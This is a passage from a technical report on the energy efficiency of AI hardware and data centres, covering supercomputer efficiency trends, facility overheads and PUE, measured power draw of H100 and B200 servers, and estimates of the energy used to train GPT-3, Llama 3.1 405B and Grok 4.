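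Power per chip must also have grown, because performance per chip rose faster (1.6x a year) than efficiency (1.34x a year). Those two rates imply that power per chip grew 1.19x a year, while dividing growth in total power by growth in the number of chips gives 1.25x. Comparing individual machines gives a similar rate. Summit, the US government machine that led in January 2019, needed 13 megawatts for 27,648 chips, or 470 watts per chip. Colossus needed about 1,560 watts per chip, an increase of 1.21x a year. Still, most of the growth in total power came from installing more chips.

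Efficiency rose more slowly from one leading supercomputer to the next than the fitted trend suggests. Summit's 16-bit peak was about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 0.27 trillion FLOP per joule. Colossus was 2.4 times as efficient six years later, a gain of about 1.15x a year. (A footnote in the paper gives Summit's peak as 10¹⁹, evidently a misprint, since the text describes Colossus as more than 50 times as fast.)

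Summit dates from 2018, so it is not in the regression. Pilz and colleagues note that several machines from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later performance trend, but the study excluded them because it had too little data from those years. The 1.34x rate therefore applies to new top-ten machines after 2019, and a different starting point could change it considerably. The comparison of Summit with Colossus is also rough, because Summit's 13 megawatts may not cover the same equipment as the estimate for Colossus.

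Pilz and colleagues attribute almost all of the efficiency gain to better chips. The fall in PUE from 1.22 to 1.10 improved efficiency by 11 per cent over six years, or 1.7 per cent a year, which leaves about 1.32x a year for the hardware. However, their method largely determines how much of the hardware gain is attributed to chips. It assumes a fixed overhead of 2.03 for the 85 per cent of systems without reported power, so it can't detect any savings in those systems' CPUs, networks or storage.

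### Comparison with chips and the Green500

The rate of 1.34x, or 34 per cent a year, is slightly below the 40 per cent that Epoch AI estimates for leading chips. Overheads cannot explain the difference, because a constant overhead multiplier lowers efficiency without slowing its growth, and improvements in PUE speed that growth up slightly.

A better explanation is that the largest machines use NVIDIA's flagship chips, which are not always the most efficient available. The V100 made up over 90 per cent of installed performance in the data set between 2019 and 2021, the A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 accounted for more than half of the total by July 2024. From the A100 to the H100, rated BF16 efficiency grew 1.29x a year, close to the 1.32x that remains after removing the PUE gain. The difference may also be noise, because the confidence interval for the supercomputers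 extends to 1.43x.

For planned machines whose chips are still unknown, Epoch AI assumes slower growth of 1.26x a year. It takes this rate from an appendix that breaks down the same paper's trends by number format and sector, so the data support growth rates other than 1.34x.

Pilz and colleagues also compare their result with the Green500, whose leaders improved 1.31x a year between 2013 and 2023. The close match is surprising because the two rates have so little in common:

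| | AI supercomputers | Green500 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 16-bit | FP64 |
| Speed | theoretical peak | measured on HPL |
| Power | mostly estimated, cooling included | measured, cooling excluded |
| Machines chosen for | speed | efficiency |
| Years | 2019 to early 2025 | 2013 to 2023 |

The growth rates still match when the years compared are more similar. The leading Green500 score rose from 16.88 GFLOP/s per watt in November 2019 to 72.73 in November 2024, also 1.34x a year. The rates match partly because both groups moved from the A100 to the H100, which roughly doubled rated efficiency in both FP64 and BF16.

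Most of the Green500 gain had come by June 2022, however, while the AI supercomputers became more efficient as H100s spread in 2023 and 2024. With Blackwell, NVIDIA raised BF16 efficiency and cut FP64 efficiency. Extending the Green500 comparison to June 2026 lowers its growth to 1.25x a year, so the two growth rates agree only if the comparison stops at the Hopper generation.

### Where the other watts go

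In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the power used by each part of an AI data centre at full load, using specifications for NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server with 72 Blackwell GPUs. Other server parts bring the total to 1.53 times the GPUs' power, network and management equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and cooling and other building loads multiply the result by 1.4. The data centre therefore uses 2.44 watts for each watt of GPU power.

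| Use | Watts per 1,000 W of GPU power | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,000 | 41% |
| Other server parts, such as CPUs and links between chips | 530 | 22% |
| Network switches between servers, management computers | 214 | 9% |
| Cooling, power conversion losses, lighting | 698 | 29% |

*The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because of rounding.*

The shares depend heavily on the multiplier for cooling and other building loads. If it were 1.2 instead of 1.4, GPUs would take 48 per cent of the power and whole servers 73 per cent. The choice of multiplier accounts for most of the difference from other published shares. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives 50 to 60 per cent for GPUs in the data centres of the largest cloud companies. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* gives about 75 per cent for servers at large sites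 designed for AI, compared with 60 per cent in data centres generally.

Comparing the breakdown with the older multipliers suggests that servers have also become more efficient. A DGX H100 needs 1.82 watts for each watt of accelerator power, while the GB200 server needs 1.53. At the same chip efficiency, the newer server would do 19 per cent more arithmetic per watt. Pilz and colleagues' fixed multiplier would not capture this gain, though their data end before Blackwell machines became common.

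### Cooling and the limit on PUE

Computing equipment turns almost all its electricity into heat, which fans, pumps and chillers must remove. A site can lower its PUE, and so do more arithmetic with the same grid connection, by using less power for cooling or by losing less when it converts the supply to the voltages that servers use. According to Epoch AI, air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ twofold in efficiency. If cooling accounts for all the overhead at a site with a PUE of 1.4, equipment that halves the overhead would lower PUE to 1.2 and raise facility efficiency by 17 per cent. A second halving would lower PUE to 1.1 and add 9 per cent, and a third would add only 5 per cent.

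PUE cannot fall below 1, the value at which all power goes to the computing equipment. Cutting a data centre's PUE from 1.4 to 1 would make it only 1.4 times as efficient, about as much as leading chips gain in a year on the 40 per cent trend. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so better cooling and power conversion could improve their efficiency by at most 9 per cent.

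The wider industry has more room for improvement. Uptime Institute, which surveys data-centre operators, puts the global average PUE at around 1.6 and assumes 1.3 for AI systems because they are mostly in new buildings. Moving a computer from a building with a PUE of 1.6 to one with 1.1 would raise facility efficiency by 45 per cent. But the major AI laboratories started in modern cloud data centres, so they already have most of this benefit (Mytton, 2026, *AI data center energy in 2026*).

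PUE also counts the fans inside a server as computing equipment, so it understates the power used for cooling. Replacing those fans with liquid cooling can save electricity without improving PUE, and may even worsen it.

Another complication is that PUE is normally an average over a year, while a site needs enough power for its hottest day. Epoch AI's 1.4 is a peak value, whereas Pilz and colleagues combined peak computing power with an average PUE, which probably understates the power that sites need. Applying Epoch AI's newer method to Colossus, with its separate allowance for networks and a peak PUE of 1.4, gives

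700 W × 200,000 × 1.82 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 407 MW

On that basis, the machine's efficiency is 0.49 trillion FLOP per joule. The estimate for the same chips ranges from 0.49 to 0.71 depending only on the choice of overheads.

### The largest sites in late 2026

Sites have kept growing faster than efficiency has improved. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year. This figure covers only computing equipment, and the record may pass from one owner to another, so it is not directly comparable with the growth of 2.0x a year for top-ten machines up to 2025.

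Estimates for the largest sites change quickly. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the computing power of the second Memphis site at 946 megawatts. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* kept that figure but ranked the site second, behind New Carlisle, an Amazon site used by the AI company Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI later raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which returned the site to first place. About 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and this margin is much wider than the difference between the two sites.

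The record for computing capacity has grown faster than the record for power. Epoch AI found that the capacity record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year, measured in 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing that by the 2.3x annual growth in power implies that efficiency grew by about 1.4x a year. The doubling times are rounded to whole months, and rounding alone means the efficiency figure could be anywhere from about 1.3x to 1.6x.

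This result is also partly circular. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site has, it infers the likely type from the owner's purchases and calculates their number from the site's power. The ratio of compute to power then mostly reflects the chip's specifications and the assumed overheads.

Colossus 2 provides better evidence because its owner, xAI's successor SpaceXAI, has disclosed both the number of chips and their power use. Epoch AI cites a stock-market filing by SpaceX that describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors using 210 megawatts and a second of 110,000 GB300 processors using 220 megawatts. GB200 and GB300 refer here to the B200 and B300 chips in NVIDIA's rack-sized servers. Epoch AI interprets the power figures as covering the servers but not the wider network or cooling.

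The filing's processor count must refer to individual GPUs. NVIDIA also uses the name GB200 for a module with two GPUs, but 210 megawatts is only 1,900 watts per processor, too little for two 1,200-watt chips. The table combines the disclosed figures with the chips' peak dense performance. It also includes Colossus for comparison, using NVIDIA's rated server power.

| Cluster | Chips | Server power | 16-bit efficiency | FP4 efficiency |
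|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, early 2025 | 200,000 H100 and H200 | 255 MW | 0.78 | none |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 1.31 | 5.2 |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 1.25 | 7.5 |

*Efficiencies in trillions of FLOP per joule of server energy.*

The first cluster is 68 per cent more efficient than Colossus in 16-bit arithmetic. The second is 5 per cent less efficient than the first in 16-bit arithmetic but 43 per cent more efficient in FP4. Rounding in the filing could explain the 5 per cent difference, but the B300 also has the lower BF16 efficiency on the data sheets.

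By August 2026, Colossus 2 had an estimated 440,000 of these chips, with a combined 16-bit peak of 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Its computing hardware needs 946 megawatts. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility needs about 1,320 megawatts and has an efficiency of 0.83 trillion FLOP per joule. Under the same assumptions, its peak speed is 5.6 times that of Colossus in early 2025, with 3.3 times the power and 1.7 times the efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, the extra power accounts for about two thirds of the increase in speed.

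## Laboratory measurements of AI workloads

Rated efficiency assumes that a chip runs at its peak speed while drawing its rated power. In measurements, AI servers usually run slower and draw less power than their ratings. The lower power alone would raise the operations per joule, but speed tends to fall much further below its rating, so delivered efficiency is usually well below the data-sheet figure.

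### The power a training server draws

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured the power draw of a server with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They took readings from the rack's power distribution unit, so their figures cover the whole server, including its fans, but not the building's cooling. They trained ResNet-152, an image classifier, and Llama2-13b, a language model with 13 billion parameters, and ran stress tests to find the server's maximum power draw.

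| Workload | Median server power | Share of the 10.2 kW rating | Reported GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% | – |
| ResNet, batches of 512 images | 4.68 kW | 46% | 36% |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 images | 6.26 kW | 61% | 77% |
| Llama2-13b | 7.92 kW | 78% | 93% |
| GPU stress test | 7.97 kW | 78% | 100% |
| GPU and CPU stress test | 8.43 kW | 83% | 100% |

The language model drew almost as much power as the GPU stress test, but the server stayed well below its rated power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined the Brookhaven data with measurements that a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, made on up to 64 servers of the same type. None of the nine workloads averaged more than 76 per cent of rated power. Training GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 64 servers used 7.67 kilowatts per server,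 slightly less than Llama2-13b used on one. Multiplying rated server power by running time therefore overstates the energy of an H100 training run by about 30 per cent or more.

Efficiency also varied widely between ResNet runs on the same hardware, depending on batch size, the number of examples a model processes between updates of its parameters. Training took almost 27 hours and 123 kilowatt-hours with batches of 512, but just over 5 hours and 30 kilowatt-hours with batches of 4,096. Both runs went through the same images 200 times, so they needed about the same amount of arithmetic, and the larger batch delivered about four times as many useful operations per joule. That is more than the 2.9-fold rise in rated BF16 efficiency from the A100 to the B200.

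Idle power of 1.86 kilowatts over the extra 21.5 hours accounts for 40 of the 93 kilowatt-hours that the larger batch saved. The rest was lost because the smaller batch gave the chips too little work at a time to use them fully. The images were only 32 pixels square, so this is probably an extreme case.

### From a 700-watt rating to measured operations per joule

Finding the delivered efficiency requires measuring operations as well as power. In *Cooling Matters*, Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2025) measured both on two servers with eight H100s each, one air-cooled and one liquid-cooled. They fine-tuned (trained further) five language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Profiling software estimated the operations, other software tracked the GPUs' power, and the servers' sensors recorded total power every 20 seconds.

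The fastest run was Gemma-2-27B on the liquid-cooled server, at 39.17 TFLOP/s per GPU. The eight GPUs together drew 3,742 watts and the whole server 5,333 watts. Fine-tuning of this kind normally uses 16-bit arithmetic, so the comparison with the H100's rating is

rated, chip only: 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 700 W = 1,413 GFLOP per joule

measured, GPUs only: 39.17 TFLOP/s ÷ 468 W = 84 GFLOP per joule

measured, whole server: 8 × 39.17 TFLOP/s ÷ 5,333 W = 59 GFLOP per joule

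The server delivered one twenty-fourth of the chips' rated efficiency. The chips ran at 4 per cent of peak speed, which alone would have cut their efficiency to one twenty-fifth of the rating. But they drew only 67 per cent of their rated power, which narrowed the gap to a factor of 17. The server's other components added 43 per cent to the power draw, which widened the gap to a factor of 24.

Monitoring software nevertheless reported that the GPUs were 93 per cent utilised. That figure is the share of time in which a GPU was running any program, however few of its circuits the program used. It does not measure useful arithmetic as a share of the GPU's peak.

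This fine-tuning method is unusually inefficient. It stores most of the model as 4-bit numbers and converts them to a wider format before multiplying them. Each GPU also handled only four examples at a time. Large training runs do better. Epoch AI gives a range of 20 to 70 per cent of peak for machine-learning training.

A stress test on the same liquid-cooled server multiplied FP64 matrices continuously and reached 54 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 81 per cent of peak, while the server drew 6.99 kilowatts. That is 62 GFLOP per joule, slightly more than the server achieved when fine-tuning Gemma, even though FP64 operations need far more energy. It also exceeds the 53 GFLOP per joule implied by the server's rated speed and power, because power fell further below its rating than speed did.

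In the stress test, the liquid-cooled server was 37 per cent more efficient than the air-cooled one, which reached only 46 TFLOP/s per GPU while drawing 8.16 kilowatts. Latif and colleagues attribute the liquid-cooled server's higher speed to cooler chips running at a higher clock frequency. In fine-tuning, the two servers were almost equally fast, but the air-cooled one drew 1.1 to 1.2 kilowatts more, much of it probably for its fans. The servers also had different CPUs, so cooling may not explain the whole difference.

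### Memory traffic and batch size

Many AI workloads run far below peak speed because the chip spends much of its time fetching data. The slowdown is greatest when a language model generates text. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the GPU reads all of the model's active parameters from memory but performs only about two operations with each.

ML.ENERGY, a benchmark project at the University of Michigan, measures the energy of running trained models. Its latest large study, by Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, covers 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 servers. It counts only the GPUs' energy, which the researchers recorded with their own measurement software. Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation on one B200. At two operations per parameter, that gives

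64 billion FLOP ÷ 0.151 J ≈ 424 GFLOP per joule

or 19 per cent of the B200's rated BF16 efficiency. The true share is somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out the operations needed to process the user's prompt.

The chip reached that efficiency by serving up to 512 requests together. In BF16, the model's parameters take up 512 billion bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that external memory uses 5 pJ per bit, so reading the parameters once takes about 2.6 joules. If the chip served a single request, it would need a full read for each token, which would take 17 times the energy per token that the B200 actually used. With 512 requests, one read produces a token for each request, so the reading energy falls to 0.005 joules per token. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five.

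Long answers limit this saving. The GPU also stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation. Requests share the model's parameters, but each needs its own stored results. On difficult science questions, the same model wrote answers 11 times as long, which left room in memory for only 128 requests at a time. Energy rose to 0.312 joules per token, so efficiency fell to about 9 per cent of the rating. About half of the increase remained when the researchers compared the two tasks at the same batch size, because the GPU had more stored data to read for each token.

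More memory can therefore save energy even if it doesn't increase peak speed. GPT-OSS 120B, a larger model, barely fits on one H100, so one could serve only 64 requests at once. Two H100s could serve 2,048 and used 68 per cent less energy per token at their best setting. When extra GPUs did not allow a larger batch, they usually increased energy per token, because the GPUs had to exchange data and each had less work to do.

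Large matrix multiplications reuse data much more, but moving it still takes energy. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, broke down the energy that a B200 used to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in an 8-bit format. Moving data took 17.9 per cent of the total:

| Data movement | Share of total energy |
|---|---|
| Reading the on-chip cache | 8.0% |
| Reading external memory | 3.8% |
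| Moving data between the chip's two dies | 3.1% |
| Delivering data to the processor cores | 3.0% |

These transfers took place while the tensor cores were calculating, so they added no clock cycles. Programmers have usually treated such transfers as having no overhead, but they still use energy.

### Communication between servers

MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark, measures the energy use of complete AI systems. The paper *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,841 results from 60 systems, ranging from microcontrollers to computing clusters. When a data-centre system runs a trained model, an external analyser measures the whole system's power for at least 60 seconds. Training clusters are too large for this method, so their owners use the servers' own sensors and may estimate the power of network switches. Both methods leave out the building's cooling.

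For training, the benchmark records the total energy needed to bring a model to a fixed quality, which includes any extra energy used when a job is spread over more chips. Fine-tuning Llama2-70b, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 64 times as many accelerators took 93 per cent less time but used 3.8 times as much energy. With perfect scaling, the energy would have stayed the same, but the accelerators spent more time exchanging results and waiting for one another, and the network also needed power.

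The result is weak evidence about runs that last for months. In the data that Newkirk and colleagues analysed, fine-tuning the same model took half an hour on one server and about two minutes on 64, so each of the 64 servers had very little work. The largest run also used a larger batch, which may have increased the arithmetic needed to reach the target quality. A long training run can give each of thousands of accelerators enough work that communication is a smaller share of the total.

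### Power that depends on the numbers

A chip's power draw also depends on the values it multiplies. Circuits use energy when a wire switches between 0 and 1, so a stream of similar numbers needs less energy than a stream of random ones. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports that an A100's power draw varied by up to 67 per cent when it multiplied FP64 matrices of the same size but different contents.

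According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the A100 reached 19.4 TFLOP/s with matrices of fixed values and 18.6 with matrices of random values. The random matrices took 67 per cent more power and 4 per cent more time, so each operation used about 74 per cent more energy. The same paper describes a later study in which Gregersen and colleagues varied the values, their order and the number of zeros, and power changed by almost 40 per cent. Running time stayed the same in their main tests, which they designed to keep the chip below its power limit.

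A benchmark that multiplies constant matrices can make a chip look much more efficient than it would be on real data. The size of this effect in AI training is less certain, because the numbers in a neural network are neither constant nor fully random.

### Voltage, clock speed and power caps

When a chip reaches its power limit, it lowers its clock frequency and voltage. A common approximation for its power is

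P = αCV²f + P₀

Here C is the capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of them that switches in each clock cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. P₀ is the background power, which the chip draws whether or not it is calculating. Charging a circuit takes energy in proportion to CV², and the clock sets how often this happens, so the switching power rises with V²f.

Dividing power by the clock frequency f gives the energy per clock cycle, αCV² + P₀/f. A slower clock allows a lower voltage, which reduces the first term, but it also makes the job take longer, which increases the second. The most efficient frequency therefore lies between the lowest and highest settings.

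As an illustration, suppose that background power is 20 per cent of a chip's total and that lowering the clock by 10 per cent allows 5 per cent less voltage:

power: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95² × 0.9 ≈ 0.85

time: 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11

energy: 0.85 × 1.11 ≈ 0.94

With a slower clock, the chip draws 15 per cent less power but runs 11 per cent longer, so it uses 6 per cent less energy. A job that spends much of its time waiting for memory is delayed less by the slower clock and saves more energy.

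Liu and colleagues found that on real chips, voltage hardly changes at low clock frequencies but rises steeply near the maximum. Lowering the clock from its highest setting therefore saves far more energy than lowering it when it is already slow.

Their tests also show that a B200 cannot sustain its peak speed on large matrix multiplications within its 1,000-watt limit. Well-written programs keep the tensor cores busy for about 95 per cent of clock cycles, but the chip has to lower its clock to stay within the limit. Once power is fixed in this way, running time is simply

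time ≈ energy ÷ power limit

Saving energy then makes a program faster. Liu and colleagues rewrote the matrix multiplication to move less data, which cut its energy use by 5.6 per cent. The new version needed 0.6 per cent more clock cycles but finished 5.2 per cent sooner because the chip could run at a higher frequency. Across 60 matrix shapes taken from language models, their programs were on average 4.9 per cent faster than the best in NVIDIA's library on the B200 and 6.6 per cent faster on the H100 NVL.

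Short benchmarks can miss this limit. For the first few hundred milliseconds under load, the B200 drew about 1,100 watts and ran 13 to 21 per cent faster than it could sustain.

Operators can also set a lower power limit. Makin and Maliakkal cite experiments at a supercomputing centre in which capping GPUs at 90 per cent of peak power cut energy use by 12 to 15 per cent and lengthened training by 3 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile, because drawing 90 per cent of the power for 3 per cent longer would save only about 7 per cent of the energy. Average power must therefore have fallen by more than 10 per cent.

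The Green500 results for Wilkes-3 provide another estimate, although for FP64 arithmetic. Its more efficient settings cut energy per operation by about 10 per cent but slightly reduced speed. If the same trade-off held at an AI site with a fixed power supply, the owner could get 11 per cent more work done by buying and running 19 per cent more chips.

### Narrower formats in practice

The H100's rated efficiency is twice as high in FP8 as in 16-bit arithmetic. Whole-system measurements show most of that gain under favourable conditions. MLPerf Power tests BERT, an older language model, at two levels of accuracy. INT8 was enough for the lower level, while the higher level needed FP16 until chips with FP8 became available. The switch to FP8 raised efficiency at the higher level from about 50 per cent to about 85 per cent of the efficiency at the lower level, a roughly 1.7-fold gain.

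The benefit is smaller when a chip is not fully loaded. Chung and colleagues compared FP8 and BF16 versions of the same language models:

| Requests served together | Cases in which FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

FP8 adds steps to convert and rescale numbers, and small batches leave more of the faster arithmetic units idle. FP8 saved at most 29 per cent of the energy, a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency. These results are for running models, so they do not show how much FP8 saves in training. Neither study isolates the effect of FP4, which accounts for much of the B300's rated improvement over the A100.

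### Delivered gains between generations

ML.ENERGY's comparison of the H100 and B200 is the best evidence on whether delivered efficiency rises as fast as rated efficiency. Chung and colleagues chose the most efficient setting on each chip that met the same limit on response time. The table compares the efficiency gains calculated from their median energy savings with those implied by the chips' specifications.

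| Measure | Gain from H100 to B200 |
|---|---|
| Rated BF16 operations per joule | 1.59-fold |
| Rated memory bandwidth per watt | 1.67-fold |
| Measured, language models | 1.54-fold |
| Measured, image generation | 1.18-fold |
| Measured, video generation | 1.04-fold |

For language models, the measured efficiency gain almost matched the rated one. Generating text depends more on memory than on peak arithmetic speed, so the B200's larger and faster memory probably accounts for much of the gain. Individual results ranged from 82 per cent less energy on the B200 to 53 per cent more.

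Energy efficiency in image and video generation improved far less than the ratings did. Chung and colleagues note that small models do not use a B200's full capacity, but this seems less likely to explain the result for video, which takes much more computation. Software better tuned for the older chip may also contribute.

Software complicates every such comparison. When companies resubmitted the same hardware to MLPerf Power's data-centre tests, efficiency improved in 89 per cent of cases, and in 18 per cent it rose by more than 50 per cent. On two language models, the benchmark's efficiency scores rose more than a hundredfold in about a year. No chip improved nearly that much, so most of the increase must have come from better software and differences between the systems entered. A chip tested soon after release may appear less efficient than it will a year later.

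Newer GPUs also brought little or no gain on a program that is not an AI workload. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) measured how many particle collisions each of ten NVIDIA GPUs could process per joule. The RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card from the generation before Blackwell, processed 517. Two Blackwell cards processed 581 (12 per cent more) and 476 (8 per cent fewer). The program probably benefits little from faster tensor cores.

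Google's emissions data put the delivered efficiency gain from TPU v5p to Ironwood between the rated gains in BF16 and FP8. Google has not said how much of the work ran in FP8, so it is unclear whether the delivered gain exceeded the rated gain for that work.

From the H100 to the B200, delivered efficiency in running models grew about as fast as rated efficiency at best, and often more slowly. There is too little evidence to tell for training. Only 12 of MLPerf Power's 1,841 results are for training, and the Brookhaven servers all used H100s. The evidence for AMD's chips is no better, because the energy measurements by McDaniel and colleagues on MI250X and MI300A machines compare number formats rather than generations. A clear answer would require measuring the energy used by the same large training job on successive chips, with software tuned equally well for each.

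## The energy cost of training large models

Developers rarely publish metered electricity use for large training runs, so outsiders estimate it from the number of operations or chip-hours, the chips' specifications and the site's energy overhead. The estimates are about 1.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, 34 GWh for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 310 GWh for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. The energy used by the largest known run roughly tripled each year over that period, although the hardware became several times more efficient in operations per joule.

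### From operations to gigawatt-hours

A run of C operations occupies its chips for C ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation) seconds, added up over all the chips. Multiplying this time by a chip's rated power gives the energy the chips would use at their rating. A further factor, R, converts this to the energy of the whole facility:

E = C ÷ (peak FLOP per joule × utilisation) × R

R = server overhead × PUE × load

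The load is the average power draw as a share of the rated maximum.

The number of floating-point operations needed to train a language model, C, is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameter. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports that Meta trained it on 16.55 trillion tokens. That gives 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ given in the same article.

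Data sheets give the peak FLOP per joule. Some developers disclose the number of operations or the chip-hours, and the two together give the utilisation. If only the chip-hours are known, the first part of the formula reduces to chip-hours × rated power. The value of R is usually assumed.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for this model on H100s with a TDP of 700 watts, figures reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. For R, the calculation below uses the DGX H100's server overhead of 1.82, the average PUE of 1.14 that Epoch AI cites for specialised AI facilities in 2023, and a load of 75 per cent, about what Newkirk and colleagues measured on H100 servers.

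chips at rated power: 30.84 million hours × 700 W ≈ 21.6 GWh

facility: 21.6 GWh × 1.82 × 1.14 × 0.75 ≈ 34 GWh

Allowing for network switches between the servers would raise the total to about 38 GWh. The load is uncertain too. In *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, Mytton also suggests 75 per cent as a rule of thumb but warns that the range is wide.

The chip-hours imply 35 per cent utilisation in BF16, slightly below the roughly 40 per cent that Meta reported for the main phase of training. Restarts and less efficient phases could explain the difference. The 39.3 million hours that Notebookcheck attributes to the 405B model also cover two smaller models, so using that total would overstate the energy by 27 per cent.

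Meta evidently calculated its emissions figures from GPU-hours rather than measured energy use, since they work out to 0.29 kilograms of CO₂ equivalent per GPU-hour for all three models. In its note on method, Meta defines power as the GPU's peak capacity adjusted for PUE, which leaves out the rest of the server.

### Grok 4

For Grok 4, even the chip-hours are an estimate. Epoch AI started from what xAI had said about the previous model, Grok 3, made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. It then multiplied:

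246 million hours × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

Starting from the operations gives a higher result. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the non-profit Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, gives 30 to 40 per cent as the usual utilisation of large training runs. At 40 per cent in BF16, the formula gives

5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (1.41 × 10¹² FLOP/J × 0.40) × 1.83 ≈ 450 GWh

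The two estimates differ because performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million chip-hours would require 57 per cent utilisation in BF16, which is unusually high. If xAI trained largely in FP8, utilisation would be 29 per cent, and 310 GWh would be reasonable. Otherwise, the run probably used fewer operations, about 3.5 × 10²⁶ at 40 per cent utilisation, or took more chip-hours.

| Term | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 4 |
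|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (reported) | 5 × 10²⁶ (estimated) |
| H100-hours | 30.84 million (disclosed) | 246 million (estimated) |
| Utilisation in BF16 | 35% (calculated) | 57% (calculated) |
| Server overhead | 1.82 (server's rating) | 2.03 (assumed) |
| PUE | 1.14 (industry average) | 1.2 (assumed) |
| Load | 75% (from similar servers) | 75% (from similar servers) |
| Facility energy | 34 GWh | 310 GWh |

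Estimates for Grok 3 suggest that Epoch AI's chip-hours for the larger model may be too low. EPRI estimates that Grok 3 used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on at least 100,000 H100s for perhaps 120 days. That would be 288 million chip-hours, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the larger model. However, the 120 days run from the cluster's start to the end of Grok 3's initial training, so the training run itself may have been shorter. Epoch AI notes that its estimates are uncertain because xAI's statements are often vague. Applying the lower overheads from the Llama calculation to Epoch AI's chip-hours gives 270 GWh, so a range of 270 to 450 GWh is more realistic than a single figure.

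Ostrovsky compares Grok 4's training with powering a town of 4,000 Americans for a year. The comparison counts all the energy the United States consumes, including petrol, heating fuel and industrial energy, not just electricity. Epoch AI divides annual US consumption of 94 × 10¹⁵ British thermal units by 340 million people, which gives about 81,000 kilowatt-hours per person. The 310 GWh for Grok 4's training therefore equals the annual energy use of about 3,800 people.

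The town would be much larger if only electricity were counted. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts annual electricity use, including industry and commerce as well as homes, at about 6,200 kilowatt-hours per person in the European Union and roughly twice that in the United States. At 12,400 kilowatt-hours each, 310 GWh would supply 25,000 Americans. It would cover the household electricity of about 29,000 homes, using Ostrovsky's average of 29 kilowatt-hours a day per home.

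### Growth since GPT-3

GPT-3 is a rough starting point for the trend. The blog article *How Much Energy Does AI Use?* gives a second-hand estimate of 1.3 GWh for training the model, and OpenAI estimated that the run took about 3.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations.

| Model | Year | Operations | Energy | FLOP per joule delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 GWh | 0.07 trillion |
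| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 34 GWh | 0.31 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 310 GWh | 0.45 trillion |

Training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as many operations as training GPT-3 and about 240 times as much energy, so delivered efficiency (operations per unit of energy) improved by a factor of nearly 7. Over five years, compute grew 4.4x a year, energy 3.0x and efficiency 1.46x. If training Grok 4 instead used 450 GWh, energy grew 3.2x a year and efficiency 1.36x. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency gains offset between a fifth and a quarter of the growth in compute. At GPT-3's efficiency, training Grok 4 would have needed about 2,100 GWh.

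Llama and Grok 4 used the same type of chip, so the apparent gain between them comes from the utilisation and overheads in the estimates, not from better hardware.

Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grows 5x a year. At that pace, someone should by now have trained a model with about eight times as many operations as Grok 4. Developers may have done so without disclosing enough for an estimate, or growth may have slowed.

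### Why power rose more slowly than energy

The power a run needs depends on how long it lasts as well as on its energy:

power = compute ÷ (efficiency × utilisation × duration)

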